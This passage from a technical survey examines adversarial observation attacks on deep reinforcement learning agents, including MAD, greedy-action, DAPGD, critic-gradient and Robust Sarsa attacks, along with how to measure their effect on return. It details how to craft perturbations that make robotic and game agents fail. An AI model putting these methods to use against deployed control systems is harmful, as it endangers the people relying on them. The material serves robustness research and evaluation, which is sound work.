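Zhang and colleagues use this form, with $\Sigma$ set to the identity matrix, against deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains a network to output a single continuous action. If the standard deviations of a policy's motors differ but all shrink in proportion, the relative weights stay the same.

The region version has a different limit as the policy becomes deterministic. For a tolerance of 0.1, the probability of acting within the region goes to 0 if the mean has moved by more than 0.1, and to 1 if it has moved by less. This is the closest continuous counterpart of a flip in the greedy action, but the evaluator has to set the tolerance, whereas the policy fixes the boundaries between discrete actions.

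For small shifts, total variation is about $0.40D$, which gives 0.24 for the first row. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for noisy DDPG policies has a constant of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. That is the constant for the summed absolute difference. The usual definition of total variation halves that sum, so its constant is half as large.

### The zero gradient at the clean observation

The gradient of the objective is

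$$\nabla_\delta D^2 = 2 J^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the means with respect to the inputs at $s+\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the mean has not moved, so $\Delta$ is zero and the greedy-action attack now has the same flat starting point as the MAD attack. FGSM started from the clean observation returns it unchanged, and PGD does the same however many steps it takes. Code that works for an Atari agent can therefore fail without any warning on a robot.

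Starting the search from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ solves the problem. The perturbation shifts the mean by about $J\delta_0$, which gives a gradient proportional to $J^\top\Sigma^{-1}J\delta_0$. The matrix $J^\top\Sigma^{-1}J$ amplifies the input directions to which the mean is most sensitive, so the search tends to move in those directions. In the one-input example, the search reaches $+0.15$ from a start at $+0.01$ and $-0.15$ from a start at $-0.01$.

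Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds fresh noise at every step instead of only at the start:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}\left(\delta_k + \alpha \nabla L(\delta_k) + \sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}\;\xi_k\right)$$

Here $L$ is the objective, $\xi_k$ is a draw from a standard Gaussian, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The projection returns the perturbation to the norm ball. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to the state before computing the gradient, for the same reason.

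Noise gets the search moving but does not show which direction is harmful. If 1.3 steers a car into a wall and 0.7 steers it away, the starting noise decides whether the attack causes a crash. A critic can settle the matter. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attack a soft actor-critic agent on HalfCheetah with the step

$$\delta = -\eta\,\frac{\nabla_x Q(s,\mu(x))}{\|\nabla_x Q(s,\mu(x))\|_2}, \qquad \text{evaluated at } x = s,$$

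where $\eta$ is the size of the perturbation. The critic keeps the true state while the gradient runs through the mean action, so the step moves the action towards lower expected return. This gradient is usually nonzero at the clean observation, because the critic's estimate normally slopes one way or the other at the policy's mean action. The price is that the attack now depends on a good critic.

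### Spread that depends on the state

The attacks are equivalent only if the attacker cannot change $\Sigma$. In the original *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the network computes only the means, and the standard deviations are separate parameters shared by all states. *Boosting Trust Region Policy Optimization by Normalizing Flows Policy* (2018) describes this as the default in a widely used code library. But *Matrix Low-Rank Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2024) lets both the mean and the standard deviation vary with the state.

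If the network also outputs $\sigma$, the attacker can make the agent's actions more or less random without moving the mean. For one motor, the loss for the density attack becomes

$$-\ln \pi(a^*|s+\delta) = \ln\sigma' + \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma'^2} + \text{constant},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the standard deviation at the attacked observation. The table compares three perturbations of a policy with $\sigma = 0.5$.

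| | Mean moves by 0.3 | $\sigma$ doubles to 1.0 | $\sigma$ halves to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density left at old mean | 84% | 50% | 200% |
| KL from clean policy | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.045 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The density attack doubles $\sigma$. The MAD attack halves it, which makes the agent stick more closely to the action the attacker wanted to suppress. Doubling and halving score equally under Bhattacharyya distance and total variation. None of the attacks shifts the mean, although that is the only one of these perturbations that affects an agent that always takes its mean action. Against such an agent, the attacker should leave $\sigma$ out of the objective and maximise the shift of the mean.

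A variable spread also gives the density attack a nonzero gradient at $\delta = 0$, where the search starts, but that gradient only points towards a larger $\sigma$. The KL divergence and the Bhattacharyya distance still have zero gradient there, because both are at their minimum when the two distributions are equal.

*ARB4WM* attacks agents whose networks predict the standard deviation as well as the mean, so its KL attack can change either or both. It also includes an attack on the policy's entropy. A Gaussian's entropy depends only on its covariance, so against a PPO agent with a fixed $\Sigma$ the entropy attack would have a zero gradient everywhere. Sun, Zheng and colleagues also distinguish between the mean and the variance in their planned attack. The basic version picks a target action and steers the victim's mean towards it, and a variant for finer control also picks a target variance.

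### Squashed and clipped actions

A Gaussian can produce values beyond a motor's limits, so some policies draw $u$ from a Gaussian and apply $a = \tanh(u)$, which squashes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The density of $a$ is the Gaussian density of $u$ divided by $1-a^2$. At a fixed action, this divisor is the same before and after the attack, so it cancels in the ratio of the two densities. Invertible transformations also leave KL divergence, Bhattacharyya distance and total variation unchanged. With a fixed $\Sigma$, the attacks therefore remain equivalent if the attacker takes $\tanh(\mu(s))$ as the greedy action.

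$\tanh(\mu(s))$ is generally not the action with the highest density. For $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it is 0.46, while the density peaks at about 0.69. For $\mu = 0$, once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.71, the density has a peak on each side and a dip at 0. If the attacker targets the peak instead in the first example, the gradient at $\delta = 0$ is no longer zero, and the attack begins by pushing the mean down, away from the peak. $\tanh(\mu(s))$ is the more useful target because an agent that acts without randomness normally takes that action.

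The bigger problem is that $D$ doesn't account for the squashing. With $\sigma = 0.5$, moving $\mu$ from 3 to 4 gives $D = 2$, although the motor command only goes from 0.995 to 0.999. Moving $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 gives $D = 1$, and the command goes from 0 to 0.46. If a robot has two motors, one in each situation, and the attacker can make only one of these shifts, the MAD attack makes the first, which barely changes the command.

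Clipping has a similar effect. Many PPO implementations leave the Gaussian unbounded and clip commands to the motor's limit. If the limit is 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, moving the mean from 1.5 to 1.8 produces a KL divergence of 4.5, but the motor still receives a command of 1 practically every time. For both squashed and clipped policies, the attacker can avoid wasting the budget by measuring the shift in the command that reaches the motor.

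With other distributions, the mean can be the wrong action to target. *Boosting Trust Region Policy Optimization by Normalizing Flows Policy* also tests mixtures of Gaussians. Under a mixture, the agent might pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, while the mean action leads straight into it. Lowering the density at the mean would then be pointless, because the agent already avoids that action.

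### DAPGD and attacks on single actions

Duan and colleagues argue that attacks on individual sampled actions have little effect on the policy's whole distribution, particularly when actions are continuous. Their distribution-aware projected gradient descent attack (DAPGD) instead maximises the Bhattacharyya distance between the clean and attacked policies. They tested it on TRPO agents in three navigation tasks, with a budget of 0.1 and 1,000 episodes in three runs.

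DAPGD did more damage than two baselines, the weak PGD attack on sampled actions described earlier and TPGD, which already compares distributions using the KL divergence.

The objection to sampled actions is sound. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the two samples, and the attacked mean is already 0.3 above the sampled clean action. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the next sample from the attacked policy falls below the clean action 27% of the time, and the gradient then pushes the mean back toward the clean action. At $\sigma = 0.1$, this happens about 0.1% of the time. Sampling therefore hurts the attack most when the policy is noisy. *ARB4WM* also describes a single sampled action as too narrow a target.

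But an attack on a single action doesn't have to use a sample. If the attacker pushes the attacked mean away from the clean mean, the gradient has no randomness. When all motors have the same fixed $\sigma$, the squared difference between the means is the KL divergence times a constant, so this attack is exactly as strong as the attack on the distribution. The comparison with PGD therefore shows how much sampling weakens the attack, and is little evidence about whether an attacker should consider the whole distribution.

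The advantage over TPGD is harder to explain. With a fixed covariance, the KL divergence is four times the Bhattacharyya distance, so their gradients differ only by that factor, which a sign step discards. Given the same start, step size and number of steps, the two attacks should produce identical perturbations, apart from rounding.

The result would make sense if the agents' covariance depended on the state, but this seems unlikely. In the original TRPO, the covariance is the same in every state. This is also true in SafePO, the code library that accompanies the safe reinforcement learning benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). SafePO's documentation of the policy network, *Model*, describes the log standard deviation as a learnable parameter outside the network that computes the mean. Duan and colleagues do not name the library they used, so it remains uncertain whether their agents' covariance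 depended on the state.

If the covariance was fixed, the difference must come from something else, such as the starting point, the number of steps or how the code computes the loss. TPGD comes from image classification, where the network outputs class scores that pass through a softmax. If the code treated mean actions as class scores, the loss would not change when every motor's action shifted by the same amount. Chance is a less likely explanation, given the number of episodes. Running both attacks from the same starting points in a few hundred recorded states would settle the question, because the perturbations should match under a fixed covariance.

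*CIVA* later compared DAPGD with the MAD attack on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts from images. The tasks were a simulated walker with continuous actions and two games with discrete actions, Pong and the survival game Crafter. Both attacks had the same budget.

| Task | Return without attack | Return under MAD | Return under DAPGD | KL under MAD | KL under DAPGD |
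|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 952 | 935 | 773 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Pong | 21 | 7 | 19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 1.84 | 1.96 |

DAPGD was stronger on the walker and weaker on both games, so its advantage does not seem general. The one-point difference on Crafter is weak evidence because each return is an average over only five episodes.

The walker result is the most informative because both attacks moved the action distribution by almost the same amount, but one reduced the agent's return by 2% and the other by 19%. On Crafter, DAPGD moved the distribution slightly further than MAD but did less damage. Part of the difference may come from an arbitrary first step, because *CIVA*'s pseudocode starts DAPGD, like the MAD attack, at $\delta = 0$.

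## Measuring whether the attack lowers the return

An attack can meet its objective without lowering the return much, as happened with the MAD attack on the simulated walker. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) states the assumption behind most attacks of this kind, that the reward will fall if a perturbation misleads the agent into a different action. To check this assumption, an evaluator has to measure the policy's output, the agent's choices and the reward separately.

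### Three measurements

The fall in greedy-action probability is

$$\pi(a^*|s) - \pi(a^*|s+\delta),$$

averaged over many states. It shows how well the search worked, because the attack tries to make this difference as large as possible. For a Gaussian policy, the density ratio at $a^*$ or the shift of the mean action takes its place.

The flip rate is the share of attacked steps in which the most probable action changes. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) likewise counts an attack on a single state as successful if the policy picks a different action there. With continuous actions, the evaluator can count the steps in which the motor command changes by more than a stated tolerance.

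The fall in return is the average return without an attack minus the average return with one. It is the only one of the three metrics that measures harm, but it is also the noisiest and gives little information about the cause.

An attack can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A large fall in probability without any flips leaves a greedy agent unaffected. Even frequent flips may barely lower the return if the replacement actions are about as good, as in Pong while the ball is far away. A few flips at decisive moments, such as next to a cliff, may lower it a lot. An attack can even raise the return. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports a Hopper agent, trained against a worst-case adversary, whose return was 2101 without an attack and 3156 under an attack guided by a critic.

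The evaluator should compute the first two measurements on a fixed set of states recorded from clean episodes. An attacked agent drifts into states it would not normally visit, so two attacks run in separate episodes would be measured on different states. It is still worth repeating the measurements during attacked episodes, because a policy may be more fragile in unfamiliar states.

Percentage drops in return can mislead when returns can be negative. *On the Tension* divides the drop by the return without an attack. Its PPO agent on the four-legged Ant task fell from 5381 to −3107 under the strongest attack, a drop of 158%. Raw returns are easier to interpret when reported alongside the return of a random policy for scale.

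### Running the policy by sampling and greedily

The evaluator should take all three measurements for both the version of the agent that samples its actions and the version that takes the top action. The fall in probability and the flip rate on recorded states are the same for both versions, but the same perturbation can harm one and leave the other unaffected, as in the car example.

The sampled and greedy versions of a policy also each need their own clean return, measured without an attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) tested both versions of PPO agents on three games from the ProcGen benchmark, with 1,000 episodes per model. Sampling scored better than greedy actions on CoinRun and Jumper but worse on Fruitbot, so one version's clean return can't safely be used as the baseline for the other.

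Comparing a sampled return with a greedy one can hide the effect of an attack. The dancing humanoid described earlier had an average return of 38.4 with sampling and 45.5 without. If an attack cut the greedy agent's return to 40, it would look harmless next to the sampling agent's clean return of 38.4. A reader can easily make this mistake, because papers often report both kinds of return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), for example, shows sampled returns in its training curves, but its table of attack results covers deterministic policies.

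### A successful attack that costs almost nothing

The three-action policy from earlier shows how far the measurements can diverge. Suppose that in the state $s = (0.6, 0.4)$ the three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −100. These are the expected returns from taking each action once and then continuing without an attack. For a sampling agent, one attacked step costs

$$\sum_a \left[\pi(a|s) - \pi(a|s+\delta)\right] Q(s,a).$$

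A greedy agent loses $Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a')$, where $a'$ is the top action at the attacked observation.

With a budget of 0.2, the greedy-action attack chooses $\delta = (-0.2, +0.2)$. The table compares this with $\delta = (-0.2, -0.2)$, which is also within the budget.

| | No attack | $(-0.2, +0.2)$ | $(-0.2, -0.2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 1 | 0.561 | 0.376 | 0.522 |
| Probability of action 2 | 0.376 | 0.561 | 0.350 |
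| Probability of action 3 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.129 |
| Flip | | Yes | No |
| Expected value when sampling | 3.12 | 3.10 | −4.19 |
| Value when greedy | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |

The greedy-action attack does very well by its own standard, lowering the probability of action 1 by 18.5 percentage points and causing a flip. But the probability goes to action 2, which is almost as good, so the sampling agent loses only about 0.02. The other perturbation lowers the probability of action 1 by just 4 points and causes no flip, but it doubles the probability of the disastrous third action, so the sampling agent loses about 7.3.

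The MAD attack chooses $(-0.2, +0.2)$ here, as the greedy-action attack does, because it gives a KL divergence from the clean policy of 0.074, compared with 0.024 for $(-0.2, -0.2)$. Measuring the whole distribution doesn't help, because the KL divergence doesn't depend on the actions' values.

Which perturbation is more harmful depends on how the agent acts. A greedy agent loses nothing under $(-0.2, -0.2)$ and loses 0.1 under $(-0.2, +0.2)$. No perturbation of this size can make action 3 the most probable, so a greedy agent can lose at most 0.1 at this step.

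A well-trained policy would probably give an action worth −100 a probability far below 6%, so the example exaggerates the size of the loss. But the objective would still not account for the actions' values if the third action were rarer.

### Raising the probability of the worst action

With discrete actions, the alternative that Pattanaik and colleagues proposed has three steps:

1. Compute $Q(s,a)$ for every action in the true state, and pick the action $a_w$ with the lowest value.
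2. Search the ball for the perturbation that maximises $\pi(a_w|s+\delta)$. The search is the same as before, with the loss $\ln \pi(a_w|s+\delta)$ in place of $-\ln \pi(a^*|s+\delta)$.
3. Give the policy the attacked observation.

In the example, $a_w$ is action 3, and the attack finds $(-0.2, -0.2)$. Qiaoben and colleagues make the same distinction, calling an attack untargeted if it misleads the agent into some sub-optimal action instead of the worst one.

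Aiming for the worst action can lower the return less than attacking the greedy action. With the Q-values changed to 10, −90 and −100, actions 2 and 3 are both terrible. The worst-action attack still targets action 3, which is hard to make likely, and lowers the sampling agent's return by 4.6. The greedy-action attack moves far more probability to action 2 and lowers the return by 18.5.

An attacker with Q-values for every action can avoid this problem by minimising the expected value directly:

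$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \sum_a \pi(a|s+\delta)\,Q(s,a)$$

Wang uses this objective against stochastic policies. In both versions of the example, it favours the more harmful of the two perturbations.

All of this requires Q-values. A DQN supplies them, but PPO normally trains only $V(s)$, which does not rank the actions. An attacker who assumes that the least probable action is the worst would be right in the example but could be wrong elsewhere, because PPO's training does little to rank bad actions correctly. It makes them all rare, and their order may depend on which ones the agent tried early in training.

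If the attacker ranks the actions wrongly, the attack can help the agent. For example, if the attacker believed action 1 was the worst, it would choose $(+0.2, -0.2)$, which raises the probability of action 1 to 0.727 and lowers that of action 3 to 0.054. With the original Q-values, the agent's expected value would rise from 3.1 to 4.0.

### Following a critic's gradient

With continuous actions, the attacker cannot list the actions and pick the worst. It can instead follow a critic downhill, as Schott and colleagues do in the attack described earlier. For a policy with mean action $\mu$, the objective is

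$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} Q(s, \mu(s+\delta)),$$

and each step of the search works as follows:

1. Compute the mean action at the attacked observation.
2. Compute how the critic's estimate in the true state $s$ changes with that action.
3. Multiply by the derivatives of the mean action with respect to the observation. The result is the gradient with respect to $\delta$.
4. Move $\delta$ against the gradient and return it to the ball.

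The true state has to stay fixed in the critic's first input, because the environment never leaves it. Zhang and colleagues found that the original attack by Pattanaik and colleagues broke this rule. It took the gradient of $Q(\hat{s}, \mu(\hat{s}))$, where $\hat{s}$ is the attacked observation, so the gradient had two parts:

$$\nabla_{\hat{s}}\, Q(\hat{s}, \mu(\hat{s})) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \hat{s}} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \mu}\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \hat{s}}$$

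The first part leads towards observations that look like bad situations, and only the second part concerns the action. The original attack then tried random points along this direction and kept the one with the lowest $Q(s, \mu(\hat{s}))$. This is the right quantity to minimize, but the attack was searching for it in the wrong direction.

The uncorrected gradient can push the observation in the wrong direction. Suppose $Q(s,a) = 5s + a$ and $\mu(s) = -s$. The uncorrected gradient is $5 - 1 = 4$, so the attack lowers the observation, which raises the action and therefore the value in the true state. The corrected gradient is $-1$, so the attack raises the observation and the value falls. Zhang and colleagues report that the corrected attack was more successful. Schott and colleagues train their critic only on clean observations, which are the only states it has to evaluate.

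PPO has no $Q(s,a)$ to differentiate, so in their tests on PPO, Zhang and colleagues searched for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat{s})$. This is a purer case of the same error. A robot that observes itself falling may make a sensible recovery movement, which may do no harm if the robot is actually standing upright.

### Robust Sarsa

An attacker can also train a new critic for an already trained policy. Zhang and colleagues call their version the Robust Sarsa attack, after Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the value of a policy's own actions.

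1. Run the fixed policy and record each state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$, next state $s'$ and next action $a'$.
2. Train a network so that $Q(s,a)$ matches $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$.
3. During the same training, penalise the network if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly.
4. Use the finished critic in the corrected attack from the previous section.

The full training loss is

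$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \left[Q(s_i,\hat{a}) - Q(s_i,a_i)\right]^2,$$

where $B(a_i)$ is a small ball around the recorded action. The ball starts at zero size and grows during training. The attacker trains critics with several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that hurts the agent most.

The penalty addresses a weakness of learned critics. A trained agent takes similar actions in similar states, so the recordings contain little evidence about other actions. The network's estimates can therefore have steep slopes that don't reflect the environment, and an attack that follows those slopes fails. The table shows average returns under the attack with and without the penalty. The first three agents use PPO, and the last uses DDPG.

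| Task | No attack | Critic without penalty | Critic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 2757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 2225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 716 | 1036 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 92 |

On the inverted pendulum, the attack had no effect with an ordinary critic, so an evaluator who tried only that critic would have called the agent perfectly robust. But on Humanoid, the attack lowered the return more with the ordinary critic than with the one trained with a penalty. Too strong a penalty may smooth away real differences between actions, so it makes sense to try both critics.

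Zhang and colleagues describe Robust Sarsa as independent of the critic, by which they mean the critic from the agent's training. The attack still depends on the quality of its own critic, and it needs more than the greedy-action attack does:

| Attack | What it needs besides the policy |
|---|---|
| Greedy-action, MAD | Nothing |
| Worst-action | A ranking of the actions by value |
| Expected value | A Q-value for every action |
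| Critic gradient | A Q-function that is accurate near the policy's actions |
| Robust Sarsa | Recorded episodes with rewards, and time to train critics |

Training and testing Robust Sarsa attackers takes modest compute. Andam and colleagues needed about 172 CPU-hours for 432 attackers against one agent, or roughly 24 CPU-minutes each.

### Attacks on ordinary PPO agents

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO agents that had no special defense. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes, with attack budgets of 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d. The combined attack minimises a weighted sum of the Robust Sarsa and MAD losses.

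| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3168 | 4620 | 5271 |
| Random noise | 2915 | 4480 | 5648 |
| Lowest $V(\hat{s})$ | 1799 | 4589 | 5495 |
| MAD | 1505 | 4469 | 1140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1036 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD | 734 | 927 | 884 |

These agents have a fixed covariance, so the MAD attack has the same optimum as the greedy-action attack. On Humanoid, the MAD attack greatly lowered the return, and Robust Sarsa lowered it only slightly more. On Walker2d, the MAD attack lowered the return no more than random noise did, while Robust Sarsa removed 80% of it. An evaluator who ran only the greedy-action attack would have concluded that the Walker2d agent was robust.

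The attack may have failed because its objective does not depend on the direction in which the action changes. If the starting noise leads to a different direction at each step, the errors partly cancel, whereas an attack that uses a critic can choose the harmful direction every time. The attack may also use its budget on motors that matter little for balance. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

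The same pattern appeared five years later in *On the Tension*, which trained 17 PPO agents per task and reported the median one. On Walker2d, MAD lowered the return from 4662 to 4507, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1062. On Ant, MAD lowered it from 5381 to 1768 and Robust Sarsa to 1097. On HalfCheetah, MAD did slightly more damage, lowering the return to 918 compared with 1049 for Robust Sarsa, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The greedy-action attack thus works well on some robots and fails on others, and one cannot tell which from its objective alone. On all three robots, attackers trained to minimise the return over whole episodes did more damage than either attack.

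In the Humanoid column, the higher return under random noise is probably due to chance in which episodes were sampled. The clean returns had a standard deviation of 1074, compared with 87 under random noise, which suggests that the agent fell early in a few of the clean episodes.

### What total variation guarantees about the return

The fall in probability would be a more useful measurement if it put a limit on the loss. Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which motivates the MAD attack, sets such a limit. Let $V(s)$ be the expected return from $s$ without an attack, $\tilde{V}(s)$ the expected return under the best possible attack, and $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward. Then

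$$\max_s \left[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \,\max_s \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|s+\delta)), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}.$$

The constant has two parts. One accounts for the reward the agent loses by acting differently in the states it would have visited anyway, and the other, with the $(1-\gamma)^2$, for the reward it loses by ending up in different states.

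Andam and colleagues point out that this constant is wrong. The original proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the first part, although the agent can lose reward at every step and not just once. With the factor restored, the two parts add up to

$$\alpha = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At a discount of 0.99, the correction only raises $\alpha$ from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, but both values are very large. Discounted returns always lie between $-100R_{\max}$ and $+100R_{\max}$, so no attack can lower the return by more than $200R_{\max}$. Once the total variation distance exceeds $200/20{,}000 = 0.01$, the theorem's bound is larger than any possible loss and therefore uninformative. In general, this threshold is $1-\gamma$, or half that if rewards are never negative.

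A distance of 0.01 is tiny. It means moving one percentage point of probability between discrete actions, or shifting the mean of a one-motor Gaussian policy by 0.025 standard deviations. In the three-action policy, even a budget of 0.05 moves 4.6 percentage points. The theorem also takes the maximum over all states, so one sensitive state makes it useless for the whole policy.

Some of the bound's looseness is unavoidable because the bound has to cover every environment, including those where a single mistake is fatal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, roughly the next 100 steps matter, and an agent with a 1% chance of taking a different action at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. If any such mistake were fatal, the loss would be large. A single mistake does less harm in most environments, but the theorem uses no information about the environment except the largest reward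 and the discount.

Andam and colleagues also replace the maximum over states with an average over the states the unattacked agent visits. This version can be informative even when a few states are sensitive, but only if the average distance is below 0.01.

*On the Tension* proves a lower bound on the loss in return. If an attacker finds a perturbation by taking small gradient steps that lower the return, the loss is at least a constant times the KL divergence, provided that the divergence is small. The paper uses this to justify the KL divergence as a substitute for the strongest attack. But the theorem assumes that the perturbation already lowers the return, so it doesn't show that every perturbation with a large KL divergence will lower it. The paper's own Walker2d result for MAD is an empirical counterexample.

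Neither theorem lets an evaluator convert a fall in probability into a fall in return. The evaluator has to run the episodes.

### A protocol for reporting the results

The following protocol combines the better practices in this literature:

1. Train at least 15 agents with the same settings, and decide how to choose the reported one before attacking any of them.
2. Measure the fall in probability and the flip rate on a few thousand recorded states.
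3. Run every agent by sampling and greedily, with no attack, with random noise of the same budget, and with each attack. Use the same starting states throughout.
4. Include the greedy-action attack, at least one attack with a freshly trained critic, and one that plans over whole episodes.
5. Tune each attack separately for each agent, then rerun the strongest one on new episodes.
6. Report the median agent, the spread between agents, and the worst episodes as well as the average.

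A noise baseline shows how much of the drop in return comes from the policy's fragility to any perturbation, rather than from the attack's choice of perturbation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) attacked a soft actor-critic agent on Ant with a budget of 0.15. MAD cut the agent's return from 6583 to −27, but uniform random noise alone produced most of that drop, cutting the return to 996.

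No single attack is the strongest against every agent. The same paper tested a robust agent with and without one component of its training. The full version kept a return of 1487 when attacked by minimising Q with PGD, and 3356 under Robust Sarsa. The version without the component kept 3462 under the Q attack and 1538 under Robust Sarsa. If an evaluator had used only one of these attacks, the choice of attack would have determined which agent ranked higher.

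The measured drop in return also depends on how well the attacker is tuned. Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers with different settings against each agent. By their count, earlier work used 30, 50 or 216. Their full evaluation of eight training methods on three tasks took about 33,000 CPU-hours. The return of one of their Walker2d agents, trained with a penalty on the KL divergence, fell from 6129 to 401. For Zhang and colleagues' agent of the same type, the return fell from 4912 to 2468 under the strongest of five attacks. The agents are different, so the extra attackers may explain only part of the gap.

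Picking the strongest of many attackers also tends to overstate its effect. If an agent's returns have a standard deviation of 1,000, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 141. Even if all the attackers were equally strong, the lowest of 2,328 such averages would be nearly 500 below the true value. With 1,000 episodes each, as Andam and colleagues used, the bias shrinks to about 110. Rerunning the chosen attacker on new episodes removes this bias.

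A similar bias can favour the defender. Andam and colleagues discarded agents that did badly against 40 trial attackers, ran the full evaluation on the rest, and reported the one that did best under attack. Their result shows what a training method can achieve with careful selection. The median of 17 agents in *On the Tension* is a better guide to what a typical training run produces.

An average can also hide rare but very low returns. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) therefore reports the lowest return under Robust Sarsa and the averages of the worst 1% and the worst 5%. For one type of Walker2d agent, these were 714, 750 and 993. These figures require many episodes, since 1% of 50 episodes is less than one episode. The paper also repeats the attack with several budgets. For a PPO agent on Walker2d, the return fell from 803 to 410 and then to 107 as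 the budget grew, a decline that would not be visible in a test at one budget.

Tables should specify whether the number after the ± sign is a standard deviation or a standard error. Zhang and colleagues give the standard deviation of the returns, while *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* gives the standard error of the mean. Over 50 episodes, the standard error is about seven times smaller, so one agent can look far more consistent than another only because its paper reports the standard error.

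## Attacks that plan over a whole episode

Choosing the most damaging attack at each step doesn't necessarily do the most damage over an episode, because an action also affects which state comes next. Suppose an agent is in a state with three actions. The best action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. The second gives no reward and also leaves it there. The third gives a reward of 1 but leads to a dead end where every later reward is 0. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that always takes the best action has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

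Suppose the attacker can perturb only one step, but can make the agent take any action there. Forcing the second action lowers the agent's immediate reward by 1 and leaves a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Forcing the third doesn't lower the immediate reward, but leaves a return of only 1. An attacker who minimises the next reward therefore forces the second action, which is the wrong choice. The greedy-action attack doesn't help either, because it ignores which action gains the probability that the greedy action loses.

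A critic is correct in this case, since the Q-values of the three actions are 10, 9 and 1. But a critic trained on clean episodes is wrong when the attack lasts more than one step. Its value of 9 for the second action is correct only if the agent takes the best action afterwards. With two attacked steps, the attacker can force the second action and then the third, which leaves the agent a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. An attacker who relies on the clean critic forces the third action immediately and leaves the agent a return of 1.

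The difference can be much larger when the attack never stops. Forcing the second action at every step leaves the agent with a return of 0. If the third action gave a reward of 5 instead of 1, the clean critic would still rank it lowest, so an attacker who followed the critic would leave the agent with a return of 5.

Russo and Proutiere make the same objection to earlier attacks in general. Those attacks use the agent's unperturbed policy or its Q-function, but an attacker who wants to minimise the return needs to know how much reward the agent will collect while the attack continues.

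### The attacker's own decision problem

An attacker can plan by treating the agent as part of the environment. Russo and Proutiere in 2019 and Zhang and colleagues in 2020 showed that attacking a fixed policy is then an ordinary Markov decision process:

- The states are the true states of the environment.
- The attacker's actions in state $s$ are the observations $\hat{s}$ inside the ball $B(s)$ around it.
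- The next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)$.
- The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, $-\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,r(s,a)$.

Let $\tilde{V}(s)$ be the lowest expected return that any attacker can force from state $s$. It satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde{V}(s') \Big].$$

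Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\tilde{V}$ solves this equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a unique solution. In the three-action example, starting from the clean value of 10, the rounds give 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, approaching 0. These first three values are also the returns under the best attack limited to one, two or three steps.

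An optimal adversary exists for the same reason that an optimal policy exists in an ordinary Markov decision process. If the attacker always picks an observation that attains the minimum, the resulting rule is the worst possible for the agent from every state. The rule needs neither randomness nor memory. If the states are continuous, the result requires mild technical conditions. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that the agent may have no policy that does best from every state against that policy's strongest adversary.

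The argument assumes that the policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation. If the agent has memory, earlier perturbations can still affect it, so the attacker's state has to include the contents of that memory.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the optimal attack on an agent that moves around a small grid with a target and several traps. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The agent went to the target when it wasn't attacked, but under the optimal attack it repeatedly ran into a trap. It looked up its actions in a table instead of computing them with a neural network, so network errors can't explain the failure.

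### Why the greedy-action attack can miss the strongest adversary

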